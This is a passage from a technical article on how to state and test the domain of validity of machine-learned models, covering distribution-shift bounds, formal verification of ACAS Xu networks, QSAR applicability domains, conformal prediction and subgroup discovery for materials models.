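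Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects. The last layer before each network's decision outputs 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct the original 128 from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the first network's accuracy. With so few dimensions, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images, so by the hull definition the networks were interpolating after all.

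But the hull predicted errors badly. With 16 numbers, about half the test images lay outside it, which allowed a comparison. Distance to the nearest training image predicted much better whether the network was right, and hull membership added little that was consistent across networks and data sets. The phone example shows why this is plausible. The centre of the Earth is inside the hull of all phones on its surface, though it is thousands of kilometres from any of them. A phone in an aeroplane is outside the hull but only about 10 km from other phones.

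These test images came from the same population as the training images, so the result provides little evidence about distribution shift. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines such a shift with a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4. It compares images by how the network's output would respond to small changes in its parameters. By this measure, the five training digits form separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 stay mixed together. Accuracy was also higher when the test data were more similar to the training data.

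Distance in a learned space is therefore a promising warning signal, and chemists have long used distances of this kind. But it is much harder to use than a printed range, because the coordinates have no names or units, a user needs the network to calculate them, and retraining can change them. Someone also has to measure how fast error grows with distance, and that relation may not hold for a new kind of image.

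### Equal test error, different domains

Two models with the same test error can have very different domains of validity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test set. Neither the data nor the test score then determines which model the developer gets.

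An epidemic is a simple example. In the standard model, infections first grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 fit those data, and so do a transmission rate of 0.7 and a recovery rate of 0.5. In the first case, each early patient infects three others, and 30% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.4 others, and 4.5% is ill at the peak. More early data of the same kind would hardly help tell the two cases apart.

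The team found the same pattern in deep learning. They trained identical networks on identical data, changing only the random numbers that start training. The resulting models had nearly equal test error but differed much more under changed conditions. Models that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, for instance, diverged on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The team reports similar results for language, health records and genetics.

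Engineers face a similar problem with the two boiling laws, which agree on Earth but differ by a factor of two on the Moon, though they can at least name gravity as the untested variable. With a model that reads retinal photographs, developers may not discover that the camera matters until a new one is used. To state a domain, a developer has to test under changed conditions, and has to test the particular model that users will get, because a retrained copy with the same score may fail under conditions that the original handles.

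### A bound on error under shift

Learning theory does offer a bound on how much worse a model can get in a new population. Ben-David et al., in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved it for models that answer yes or no:

new error ≤ old error + D + λ

D measures how different the two populations are relative to the class of models the developer is choosing from, such as all possible settings of one network's parameters. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of each population, and D is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. λ (lambda) is the lowest total error, adding the errors on the old and new populations, that any single model in the class could achieve.

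Suppose a pneumonia model is wrong on 5% of X-rays at its own hospital and D is 8%. Suppose also that the best possible model would be wrong on 1% of X-rays at each of the two hospitals, so λ is 2%. The first model's error at the second hospital is then at most 5% + 8% + 2% = 15%.

The developer can measure the old error on a test set. Estimating D requires only unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals, at least in principle and for classes of limited complexity. Measuring λ requires correct diagnoses from the new hospital, and a user who had enough of those could count the model's mistakes directly. λ can also be large when D is zero. If the two hospitals' X-rays look identical but the second hospital uses a different definition of pneumonia that changes 10% of diagnoses, λ is at least 10%.

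For large networks, D is little help either. If some setting of the network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, one model could answer yes only for the new hospital while another always answered no. The two would never disagree on old X-rays and always disagree on new ones, so D would be 100% and the bound would guarantee nothing. Differences between scanners may make the hospitals easy to identify. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that separates the change in inputs from the change in the rule linking inputs to answers. Its term for inputs is twice the total variation distance, so the term reaches 200% when the two populations don't overlap.

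D is large when the class contains models that agree on the training distribution but disagree on the new one, which is close to what D'Amour and colleagues observed. The bound shows which quantities must stay small for a model to remain accurate on the new distribution, but it rarely gives a number useful enough to put in a handbook.

### A proof for every input in a box

For some networks, formal verification lets a computer prove a statement about every input within stated limits, including untested ones. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had computed a table of the right advice for each situation, but it took up over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

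Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), the direction to it (θ), its heading relative to one's own (ψ), and the two aircraft's speeds. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks is used.

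Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that such networks should have. The third concerns an aircraft straight ahead and approaching:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians
- ψ ≥ 3.10 radians
- own speed ≥ 980 feet per second
- other aircraft's speed ≥ 960 feet per second

Whenever all five conditions hold, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The team proved this for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours of computing.

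The proof is possible because each of a network's 300 internal nodes only adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we fix which nodes pass on zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in the box breaks the property. Trying every combination would mean checking 2^300 cases. Reluplex leaves most nodes undecided and splits into cases only when necessary, which happened about 1,240 times per network for this property.

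Of the statements of limits in machine learning, this is the most like a handbook entry. The variables have units and can be measured with instruments. The claim also covers every point in the box, whereas a formula's stated range is usually based on scattered tests.

### How far verification reaches

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of those tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check the first property alone, and it did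 not get an answer for four of the 45 networks.

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues list is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, which organisers have used since 2022. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. Newer designs are harder to verify. One set consists of vision transformers, image models from the same family as today's language models. Its proposers deliberately kept them small, at about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. One other tool reported proofs of all 200, but it had ten incorrect or unsupported results elsewhere.

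Parameter counts make the progress look greater than it is, because the input ranges for images are tiny. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounters, whereas an image property typically states only that small changes in the brightness of one photograph will not alter the answer. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by 1/255 of the full scale. Another set of properties covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

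Training for larger boxes reduces accuracy. One classifier of small photographs, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, is right on 84% of test images. For 66% of all test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is correct throughout the box. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Many tools produce proofs for exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware.

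### The specification and the world

Even a perfect proof would show only that a network meets its written specification, which can be too weak or wrong. In the property set out above, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they are less than a second apart. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. The proof rules out a disastrous piece of advice, but even good advice at that point might not prevent a collision.

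Another of the ten properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the expectation was wrong. They left the most important question, whether following the advice avoids collisions, for future work. The answer depends on how aircraft move and how accurate the sensors are, and neither is part of the network.

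The gap is wider for images. A specification that X-rays within 2/255 of a given one must get the same diagnosis doesn't require that diagnosis to be correct. A network that calls every patient healthy would satisfy this specification for every X-ray. A hospital wants the network to report pneumonia whenever the patient has it, but nobody can write that requirement as inequalities on 50,176 pixels.

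Algebra alone can show that Nu increases with Re in the Dittus-Boelter equation, over any range. But people had to measure temperatures in real pipes to learn that the equation can be wrong by 25%. A verified network must likewise be compared with measurements before anyone can state its error over the box of inputs for which it was verified.

A specification can set limits partly on quantities measured in the real world, as one set of problems in the 2026 competition shows. The problems concern a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The developers put a second network in front of it, which generates the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The specification then limits these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the position and heading can be measured on the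 ground. Nine tools settled all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only the views that the second network can generate, so they don't apply to a wet runway at dusk if it never generates one.

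## Applicability domains in chemistry and how well they predict error

Chemists have tried for more than twenty years to state domains of validity for learned models, largely because regulators ask for them. REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, came into force in 2007. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) explains that the law lets companies use a model's prediction where measurements are missing, provided they can show that the model is valid. The regulator then has to judge a prediction about an untested substance, made by a model fitted to other substances.

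Most of these are QSAR models (quantitative structure-activity relationships), which predict a property of a chemical from its structure. Chemists call such a model's domain of validity its applicability domain. Sahigara and colleagues studied two models of the bioconcentration factor, the concentration of a chemical in a fish divided by its concentration in the water. Each model is a small neural network whose five inputs, called descriptors, are numbers calculated from the molecule's structure. The training data were 378 chemicals with measured factors. On 95 other chemicals, drawn at random from the same collection, the first model's root-mean-square error was 0.60 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4. On 108 chemicals from a different collection, it was about 0.83, or a factor of nearly 7. A useful applicability domain would identify the chemicals responsible for that increase before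 anyone measured their factors.

### What regulators ask for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, agreed in November 2004 on five things that should accompany a QSAR model for regulatory use:

1. A defined endpoint, meaning the property that the model predicts.
2. An unambiguous description of the algorithm.
3. "A defined domain of applicability".
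4. Measures of how well the model fits its training data and predicts new chemicals.
5. An explanation in terms of chemistry or biology, where possible.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns these principles into checklists. It defines the applicability domain as the range of structures and predicted values in which the model predicts "with a given reliability". Assessors use one checklist to judge whether the developer has described the domain in enough detail to place a substance inside or outside it, and another to judge whether the substance at hand is inside. They can grade the uncertainty of each point as low, medium or high. If the substance is clearly outside, they should disregard the prediction unless they have a good reason to keep it, such as needing a value for a decision when nobody can run the test.

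In principle, this covers most of the five parts of an engineering statement: limits, an error, the tests behind it, and what to do outside the limits. But the OECD prescribes no method for drawing the limits, because it considers several valid, so two developers can give the same model different domains. According to the framework, a narrower domain also generally makes a model look more accurate. A low error may therefore result as much from a developer's cautious choice of domain as from a good model.

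Even when a substance is inside a model's domain, the prediction may be wrong, so assessors also have to look at how well the model did on similar substances. Some models search a molecule for fragments known to be harmful. When such a model finds none, the molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that was missing from the training data.

### Five ways to draw the boundary

**Descriptor ranges.** The simplest domain is a table of each descriptor's lowest and highest values in the training data, which has the drawbacks already described for models with many inputs. A common variant first rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the training data vary most. This accounts for correlated descriptors, but the box defined by the new ranges can still contain large regions with no training data.

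**Leverage.** This measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread of the descriptors and the correlations between them:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the new chemical's list of descriptors, with a 1 in front for the model's constant term, and X is the table of these lists for the training chemicals. In linear regression, if the measurements scatter around the true line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at x is exactly σ√h. The average of h over the training set is p/n, for p fitted parameters and n chemicals, and the usual warning threshold is three times that. A linear model with five descriptors, a constant and 378 training chemicals would have a threshold of 18/378, or 0.048.

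**Nearest neighbours.** This method measures the average distance from the new chemical to the k most similar ones in the training set. For whole structures, chemists often use a fingerprint, a list of perhaps 1,024 zeros and ones. Each position stands for certain small arrangements of atoms and holds a one if the molecule contains any of them. If one molecule has a ones, another has b, and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

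T = c / (a + b − c)

and their distance is 1 − T. Two molecules with 40 and 50 ones, of which they share 30, have a similarity of 30/60 = 0.5.

A cut-off is then needed to determine which distances put a compound outside the domain. In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) average a new compound's distance to its three nearest training compounds and compare the result with the same average for the training compounds. If the training compounds' averages have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.12, a new compound at 0.65 is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, only about 2% of compounds would be that far above the mean. This is below the 5% cut-off, so the new compound is outside the domain.

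**Density.** This method places a smooth hill on each training chemical, highest at the chemical itself and falling off with distance. The sum of the hills' heights at a new chemical's position estimates how densely the training data cover that position. The chemical is outside the domain if this sum is lower than it is for nearly all training chemicals. Unlike a box or a convex hull, this domain can have holes. The developer chooses the width of the hills, and if they are very narrow, almost every new chemical is outside.

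**Disagreement within an ensemble.** The developer trains N versions of the model on random resamples of the training data and calculates the standard deviation of their predictions f₁ to f_N for the new chemical:

s = √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² / (N − 1)]

where f̄ is their mean. A large s suggests that the training data don't determine the answer. Because s depends on the model as well as the inputs, an unusual descriptor that hardly affects the prediction adds little to it. But models trained on similar data can also agree and all be wrong.

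### One compound, two verdicts

These methods can give opposite answers for the same compound. For example, a hypothetical model might use a single descriptor, log P, which measures how much more a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Its training set has 50 compounds with log P spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and 50 with log P spread evenly from 4.5 to 5.5. The new compound has a log P of 3.

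With one descriptor and a constant, leverage reduces to h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the training mean. Here x and x̄ are both 3, so the second term is zero and h is 1/100 = 0.01, its lowest possible value. The warning threshold is 3 × 2/100 = 0.06, so by this measure the compound is as far inside the domain as it can be.

However, the new compound is about 1.5 units from its three nearest training compounds, whereas training compounds are typically about 0.03 units from their own three nearest neighbours. By this method, the new compound is far outside the domain.

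Whether leverage or nearest neighbours gives the right answer depends on how the property behaves between the two groups. If it is linear in log P, the compounds at either end determine the line well, and the prediction at 3 is the most reliable the model can make. If the property peaks in the middle, the prediction could be badly wrong. Leverage assumes the model's form is correct, which is reasonable when chemistry supports that form, as physics does for pipe flow. Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume this, so they also reject predictions that a sound theory would justify.

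### What comparisons have found

Sahigara and colleagues applied ten versions of these methods to their two bioconcentration models. The table gives five of the results for the first model. "Extra error" is the typical error for chemicals outside the domain minus that for chemicals inside, in logarithmic units. It should be large and positive for a good domain.

| Method | Outside, of 95 from the same collection | Extra error | Outside, of 108 from another collection | Extra error |
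|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor ranges | 0 | none outside | 2 | 1.80 |
| Distance from the centre, equivalent to leverage | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

On chemicals from the same collection, the domains hardly helped, and two of them excluded chemicals that the model predicted better than the ones they kept. The domains helped more on the other collection. The range-based domain excluded only two chemicals, but the model's errors on those were very large. The nearest-neighbour domain excluded 11 and lowered the typical error on the rest from 0.83 to about 0.68, based on the accuracy scores in the study. The density-based domain excluded 46 and lowered it to 0.64.

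Nearest neighbours seemed to offer the better trade-off between error and chemicals removed in the first model, but density did in the second. There, nearest neighbours removed 8 of the 108 chemicals and lowered the error only from 0.81 to 0.78, while density removed 47 and lowered it to 0.58. Both models predict the same property from the same training chemicals, but they use different sets of five descriptors. If the ranking of methods changes between models this similar, a developer can't safely rely on a ranking from someone else's comparison. The results also depend on small numbers of chemicals, and much of the first model's improvement came from removing three whose bioconcentration it had badly underestimated.

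The cut-off mattered as much as the method. With one measure of distance from the centre, between 0 and 38 of the 108 chemicals fell outside the domain, depending on which of five common rules set the threshold. One of those rules puts the boundary at the training compound farthest from the centre, so a single unusual compound can determine it. *SbD4Skin by EosCloud*, which describes a tool for predicting skin damage, uses that rule for its descriptors. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods to Evaluate Cardiotoxicity* uses another permissive rule, under which a chemical is a candidate for removal only if all five domain methods place it outside. This rule cannot exclude more chemicals than the most lenient of the five methods. One of those methods, descriptor ranges, excluded two of the 108 chemicals for the first bioconcentration model.

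Another test ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy and counts how many a user could accept before their average error exceeds a set limit. Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, applied this test to several standard regression models on five public data sets. Disagreement within an ensemble ranked first, with 62% of test cases accepted on average, followed by leverage with 48% and the average distance to five neighbours with 46%. Tetko and colleagues had also ranked ensemble disagreement first in 2008, for models of toxicity to a single-celled pond organism.

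The averages hide large differences. For house prices in California, leverage accepted 68% of cases and the ensemble 48%. The team also tried a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value and so provides its own measure of uncertainty. That measure accepted 68% of cases when applied to the network's own predictions and 45% when applied to those of other models. A measure of trust seems to work best when it comes from the model that makes the prediction.

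This comparison is of limited relevance to new chemicals because its data describe houses, buildings, shellfish and wine, and Khurshid and colleagues split them at random into training and test cases. It therefore shows which measures best separate easy cases from hard ones within a single population, but an applicability domain also has to work when the population changes.

### Why a compound inside the domain can still go wrong

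Sheridan and colleagues at the drug company Merck reported in 2004 that similarity to the training molecules is a good guide to prediction accuracy. But very similar molecules sometimes have very different effects, and chemists call such a pair an activity cliff. A domain based on similarity will include a new molecule that closely resembles training molecules, even if its effect is very different from theirs. Merck's researchers evidently consider this a serious problem, since the title of a 2022 paper by Sheridan's team on the models in use at the company ends with "Activity Cliffs Rule".

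Errors inside a domain also tend to cluster in particular subgroups of compounds. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* (2024) re-examined five published models, three that predict binding to the androgen receptor and two that predict passage through membranes. It used decision trees to split the compounds into subgroups with high and low error rates. The large majority of the predictions that the domain methods had wrongly marked as reliable were in the subgroups with the highest error rates.

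Part of that result comes from the method, because the trees look for groups in which errors are common. Still, such groups existed, and the domain methods classed them as inside the domain. An average error for the whole domain would hide them, just as marginal coverage can hide a poorly covered group. The paper recommends that developers analyse errors this way before relying on any domain method. This analysis requires measured values for enough compounds of each kind, so it can't help with a family of molecules that nobody has tested.

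### The case for replacing the index with an interval

Applicability domain methods usually output a flag or a score, and neither translates into an expected error. Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Heuristics* that conformal prediction fills this gap. They worked with VEGA, a free program with more than 100 QSAR models. VEGA gives each prediction a domain index from 0 to 1, which combines similarity to the training chemicals, descriptor ranges and structural warnings. No theorem connects even a high index, such as 0.8, to the true value, and scores from different programs aren't comparable.

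The team left the VEGA models unchanged and trained a second set of models to predict the size of VEGA's error from a chemical's fingerprint. The predicted error sets the relative width of each conformal interval, though an existing domain measure can be used instead. With this method, calibration turns a measure such as distance to the training data into an interval that misses the true value at a known rate.

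Two of their examples show why an interval can be more useful than a flag. For the weedkiller trifluralin, VEGA predicts the highest dose that does not harm the liver and gives the prediction a perfect index of 1. The 90% interval runs from about 8 to 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It contains the measured value, about 154, but an interval that wide supports hardly any decision, so the perfect index is misleading here.

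The opposite happened with 2,3,4-trichloroaniline, which has an index of 0 in a model that sorts chemicals by their toxicity to fish. A regulator who followed the flag would have thrown the prediction away. The conformal set contained the two most toxic classes, and the true class was the second most toxic. In both classes, less than 10 milligrams per litre kills half the fish, so the regulator could have treated the chemical as acutely toxic without knowing which class was right.

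For the regression models, which predict a number, Jeliazkova and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage and report between 85% and 95% for all but one. Prediction intervals tended to be wider for chemicals with a low domain index. The correlation between index and width was negative for 80% of 52 models, although the calibration did not use the index. They conclude that conformal prediction formalises what domain indices only approximate.

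The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of models suggests. The coverage figures combine VEGA's training and test sets, so they include chemicals the developers used to fit the models and others the team used for calibration, for which 90% coverage is automatic. A separate check in the same study found at least 90% coverage on all but two data sets, which each had only 10 to 12 test molecules, but the chemicals in this check also came from VEGA's own collections.

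The link with the index is also weaker than some of the numbers suggest. The median rank correlation across the 52 models was a modest −0.33. The team then applied 44 regression models to about 500,000 chemicals from a US Environmental Protection Agency inventory and reported a perfect correlation of −1.00, but that figure compares average interval widths across bands of the index. The average interval narrowed from 47% of the range of the training data in the lowest of four bands to 26% in the highest. Individual chemicals can still depart widely from this trend.

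The inventory is also the part of the study closest to regulatory use. Half of the 22 million predictions had an index below 0.5, and only 1.8% had a high index. Jeliazkova and colleagues treated the true values as unavailable, so they could measure how wide the intervals were but not how often they contained the true value.

### What happens to the intervals on new chemistry

To study that question, Hosni and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and tested them on compounds that differed from the training data. Some tests used compounds that chemists had measured later than the training compounds. Others used a cluster split, which groups similar molecules and keeps whole groups out of training, so that each test molecule is at least a minimum distance from every training molecule.

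Their intervals were adaptive too. They widened the interval when the trees in the forest disagreed, and set the target at 68%, roughly one standard deviation either side of the prediction. Their illustration uses 2,768 compounds tested against COX-2, an enzyme that many painkillers block:

| | Random fold | Cluster fold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in log units | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Average width of interval | 1.35 | 1.49 |
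| Coverage, with a target of 68% | 69% | 61% |

On the random fold, the method performed as theory predicts. On the cluster fold, the typical error was 26% larger but the intervals were only 10% wider. The trees' predictions varied more for the unfamiliar compounds, but not enough to match the increase in error. This comparison uses a single pair of folds, with a different forest for each, so the exact size of the drop in performance means little.

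Hosni and colleagues then asked whether a simple nearest-neighbour domain could identify the compounds with unreliable intervals. They applied the three-neighbour rule described earlier to 21 public data sets with cluster splits. About three-quarters of the time, average coverage was lower outside the domain than inside it. Coverage inside the domain came close to 68% for several data sets but did not reach it for any.

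The most realistic test used log P measurements for about 22,000 compounds from Syngenta, the agrochemical company that funded the study. At each of four dates, the team trained on everything measured so far and predicted the next 231 to 341 compounds. Average coverage inside the domain exceeded 68% at two of the dates and came very close at a third, while coverage outside the domain was below 68% at all four.

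These differences are mostly in the same direction, but few are statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences in coverage on the 21 public data sets was significant, and only one of the four on Syngenta's log P data was. The team suggests that some tests had too few compounds on one side of the boundary to detect a real difference.

The results were more mixed for models that classify compounds as active or inactive. For these models, the team used Venn-ABERS prediction, a relative of conformal prediction that produces calibrated probabilities. Of 12 drug-related data sets with later test compounds, the domain separated better from worse probabilities in 25% to 92%, depending on how the team scored them, compared with about half for an uninformative domain.

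The domain can also exclude many compounds. In those 12 data sets, 57% to 96% of the later compounds fell outside it, compared with 15% to 39% for Syngenta's data and 2% to 4% for a more varied set of toxicity tests. A drug project that used only predictions inside the domain would sometimes have to discard nearly all its predictions.

### How far the two studies conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of test compounds.

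| | Jeliazkova and colleagues | Hosni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 100 existing VEGA models | Random forests trained for the study |
| What widens an interval | A second model's estimate of the error | Disagreement among the trees |
| Target coverage | 90% | 68% |
| Compounds used to measure coverage | VEGA's own training and test sets | Later compounds and clusters left out of training |

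Both teams find the promised coverage when the test compounds resemble the calibration compounds. Jeliazkova and colleagues acknowledge that new chemicals often differ systematically from the training data, and that coverage may then fall. They describe conformal prediction as a complement to applicability domains, but they also suggest comparing predictions by interval width instead of by the many existing domain measures.

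The two teams differ on whether a user would notice the problem. Jeliazkova and colleagues expect wider intervals to alert the user to a loss of coverage. The COX-2 intervals did widen, but a chemist who saw an average width of 1.49 instead of 1.35 would have had no reason to suspect that the rate of misses had risen from 31% to 39%. The VEGA error models could have the same weakness. Those for regression use decision trees, whose estimates stay roughly within the range of errors in their training data, so they can't predict much larger errors on a new kind of molecule.

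VEGA's own results also suggest that the domain index adds information that the intervals lack. If the intervals already reflected all the information in the index, coverage would be the same at every index level. Instead, it was 88.8% for chemicals with a low index and 99.2% for those with a high one, so misses were 14 times as common in the low group. Some of that gap may arise because the training chemicals, which the models fit best, also tend to have a high index. A cleaner test, which neither study ran, would measure the coverage of VEGA's intervals separately for each index level, using chemicals tested after the models were built.

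For now, it is safer to use a conformal interval and an applicability domain together. The interval gives the error, and the domain gives the limits within which that error holds. Software already makes this easy. ProQSAR, a free toolkit (Phan, Phan and colleagues, 2026), attaches a conformal interval or set and a domain flag to each prediction. For compounds outside the domain, Hosni and colleagues suggest that users assume the greatest possible uncertainty.

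Hosni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which replacing the calibration set with more recently tested compounds restored some of the lost coverage, and all of it for some data sets. This recalibration requires new measurements. Weighting for covariate shift has been less successful with molecules, because chemists often have too few structures from the new area to estimate how the population has changed.

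## Domains written as inequalities on measurable quantities

Most applicability domains in chemistry describe where the training data lie. Another approach starts from a model's errors on test cases and searches for a few simple conditions under which those errors are small. The result can look much like the range of a pipe formula. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, did this for models that predict the energy of metal oxides. One of their domains is:

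- at least 50 atoms in the unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout a crystal
- an angle of at most 98.83° between the two longest edges of the unit cell
- an average distance of at most 2.06 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between neighbouring aluminium and oxygen atoms

Anyone who has the crystal's structure can check all three conditions without running the model.

### Describing crystals in plain terms

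The materials are oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, some of which might serve as transparent conductors in touch screens and solar cells. The same atoms can often form several crystal structures, and the one with the lowest formation energy is the most stable. Calculating that energy from quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train models to screen candidates quickly.

Sutton and colleagues took 3,000 oxides with calculated energies from a public competition, trained their models on 2,400 and tested them on the other 600. They compared three ways of turning a crystal into a list of numbers. MBTR (many-body tensor representation) records how often each distance between pairs of atoms occurs. SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) describes the surroundings of each atom out to a fixed radius. The n-gram method, which won the competition, counts chains of bonded atoms. The average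 errors were almost the same, at 14.2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom for MBTR, 14.1 for SOAP and 14.7 for the n-gram method.

These lists contain between 472 and 1,400 numbers, so a domain stated in them would be unreadable. The team therefore also described each crystal with about 20 familiar quantities, such as the edges and angles of the unit cell, the share of each metal and the distances between neighbouring atoms. A domain can use these quantities even if they are not inputs to the model. This avoids much of the difficulty of stating a domain for a model with many inputs, provided that the familiar quantities capture what causes the model's errors.

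### How the search scores a domain

The search technique, subgroup discovery, looks for a set of inequalities, joined by "and", with the highest impact:

impact = (s/k) × (average error of all k cases − average error of the s cases inside)

The first factor is the coverage, the share of cases inside the domain. The second is the reduction in error. Suppose ten oxides have errors of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 16, 24, 30 and 30, which average 14. Three candidate rules might then compare as follows:

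| Rule | Errors inside | Coverage | Average error inside | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 atoms | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 |
| At least 50 atoms and short bonds | 4, 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9 |
| At least 20 atoms | all except the two 30s | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |

The first rule wins. The second has a lower error but leaves out too many oxides that the model predicts well.

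Rearranging the formula shows that each oxide inside the domain adds (14 − its error)/10 to the impact, so an oxide raises the impact if its error is below the model's average and lowers it otherwise. The search therefore finds where a model does better than its own average, which may still not be good enough for the user. An engineer would normally start from the error the design can tolerate. Sutton and colleagues describe an adjustable exponent that changes the balance between coverage and error, but it doesn't set a maximum error.

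A search through many rules will find some that fit the test errors by luck. The team therefore divided the 600 test oxides into six groups of 100, searched for a rule on five groups, and measured its performance on the sixth. They did this six times, leaving out a different group each time, and kept the rule they found most often. They found the MBTR rule in four of the six runs.

### Three similar models with different domains

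The team judged the errors against a tolerance of 24.9 meV, half the average energy gap between the most stable structure and the next most stable. Larger errors can easily lead to the wrong structure being ranked most stable.

| Model | Coverage of domain | Average error, overall | Average error, inside | Errors above 24.9 meV, overall | Errors above 24.9 meV, inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 44% | 14.2 | 7.6 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
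| SOAP | 78% | 14.1 | 11.7 | 13.3% | 9.0% |
| n-gram | 52% | 14.7 | 10.2 | 16.2% | 10.8% |

Average error gives no reason to prefer any of the three models, but only the MBTR model is accurate enough for screening inside its domain. The other two still make too many large errors inside theirs. The figures also imply that the MBTR model's average error outside its domain is about 19 meV, with more than a fifth of its errors there above the tolerance. The domains also differ, since for any two of them, only 57% to 66% of the oxides in at least one are in both.

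A domain's limits can also help explain why a model fails. The SOAP domain requires the longest edge of the unit cell to be at most 3.87 times the shortest. Sutton and colleagues suspected that this requirement arose because their SOAP model described each atom's surroundings only out to 10 ångströms, while some unit cells were up to 24 ångströms long. When they extended the radius to 30 ångströms and repeated the search, the requirement disappeared. This limit came from the model's design, whereas the limit on Re came from the physics of the flow, which turns laminar there.

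The team also tested a deliberately weak model that used only the average properties of the atoms in each oxide, so it gave the same prediction for every structure with the same composition. Its best domain covered 85% of the oxides but lowered the average error only from 65.5 to 60.2 meV, a reduction within the variation between runs. A model may therefore have no domain worth stating. Impact alone would not show this, because the weak model's domain scores 0.85 × 5.3 = 4.5 meV, higher than the MBTR domain's 0.44 × 6.6 = 2.9 meV. Impact is useful for comparing domains of one model but not for comparing models.

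### What the oxide rule leaves out

The 1.7% is three of about 176 oxides (44% of four groups of 100). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The groups also weren't fully independent tests, since each one helped to find the rule in the runs where it wasn't held out.

A more serious limit is that the test oxides came from the same collection as the training oxides. All 3,000 contain only aluminium, gallium, indium and oxygen, and fall into six families of crystal symmetry. The rule omits these conditions because they never varied, just as gravity never varied in the boiling tests. A fuller entry would restrict the model to those metals and symmetries, give the three inequalities and the errors inside them, and specify the quantum-mechanical calculation for anything outside those limits. It would have nearly all the parts of an engineering statement, although its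 errors would be relative to calculated rather than measured energies.

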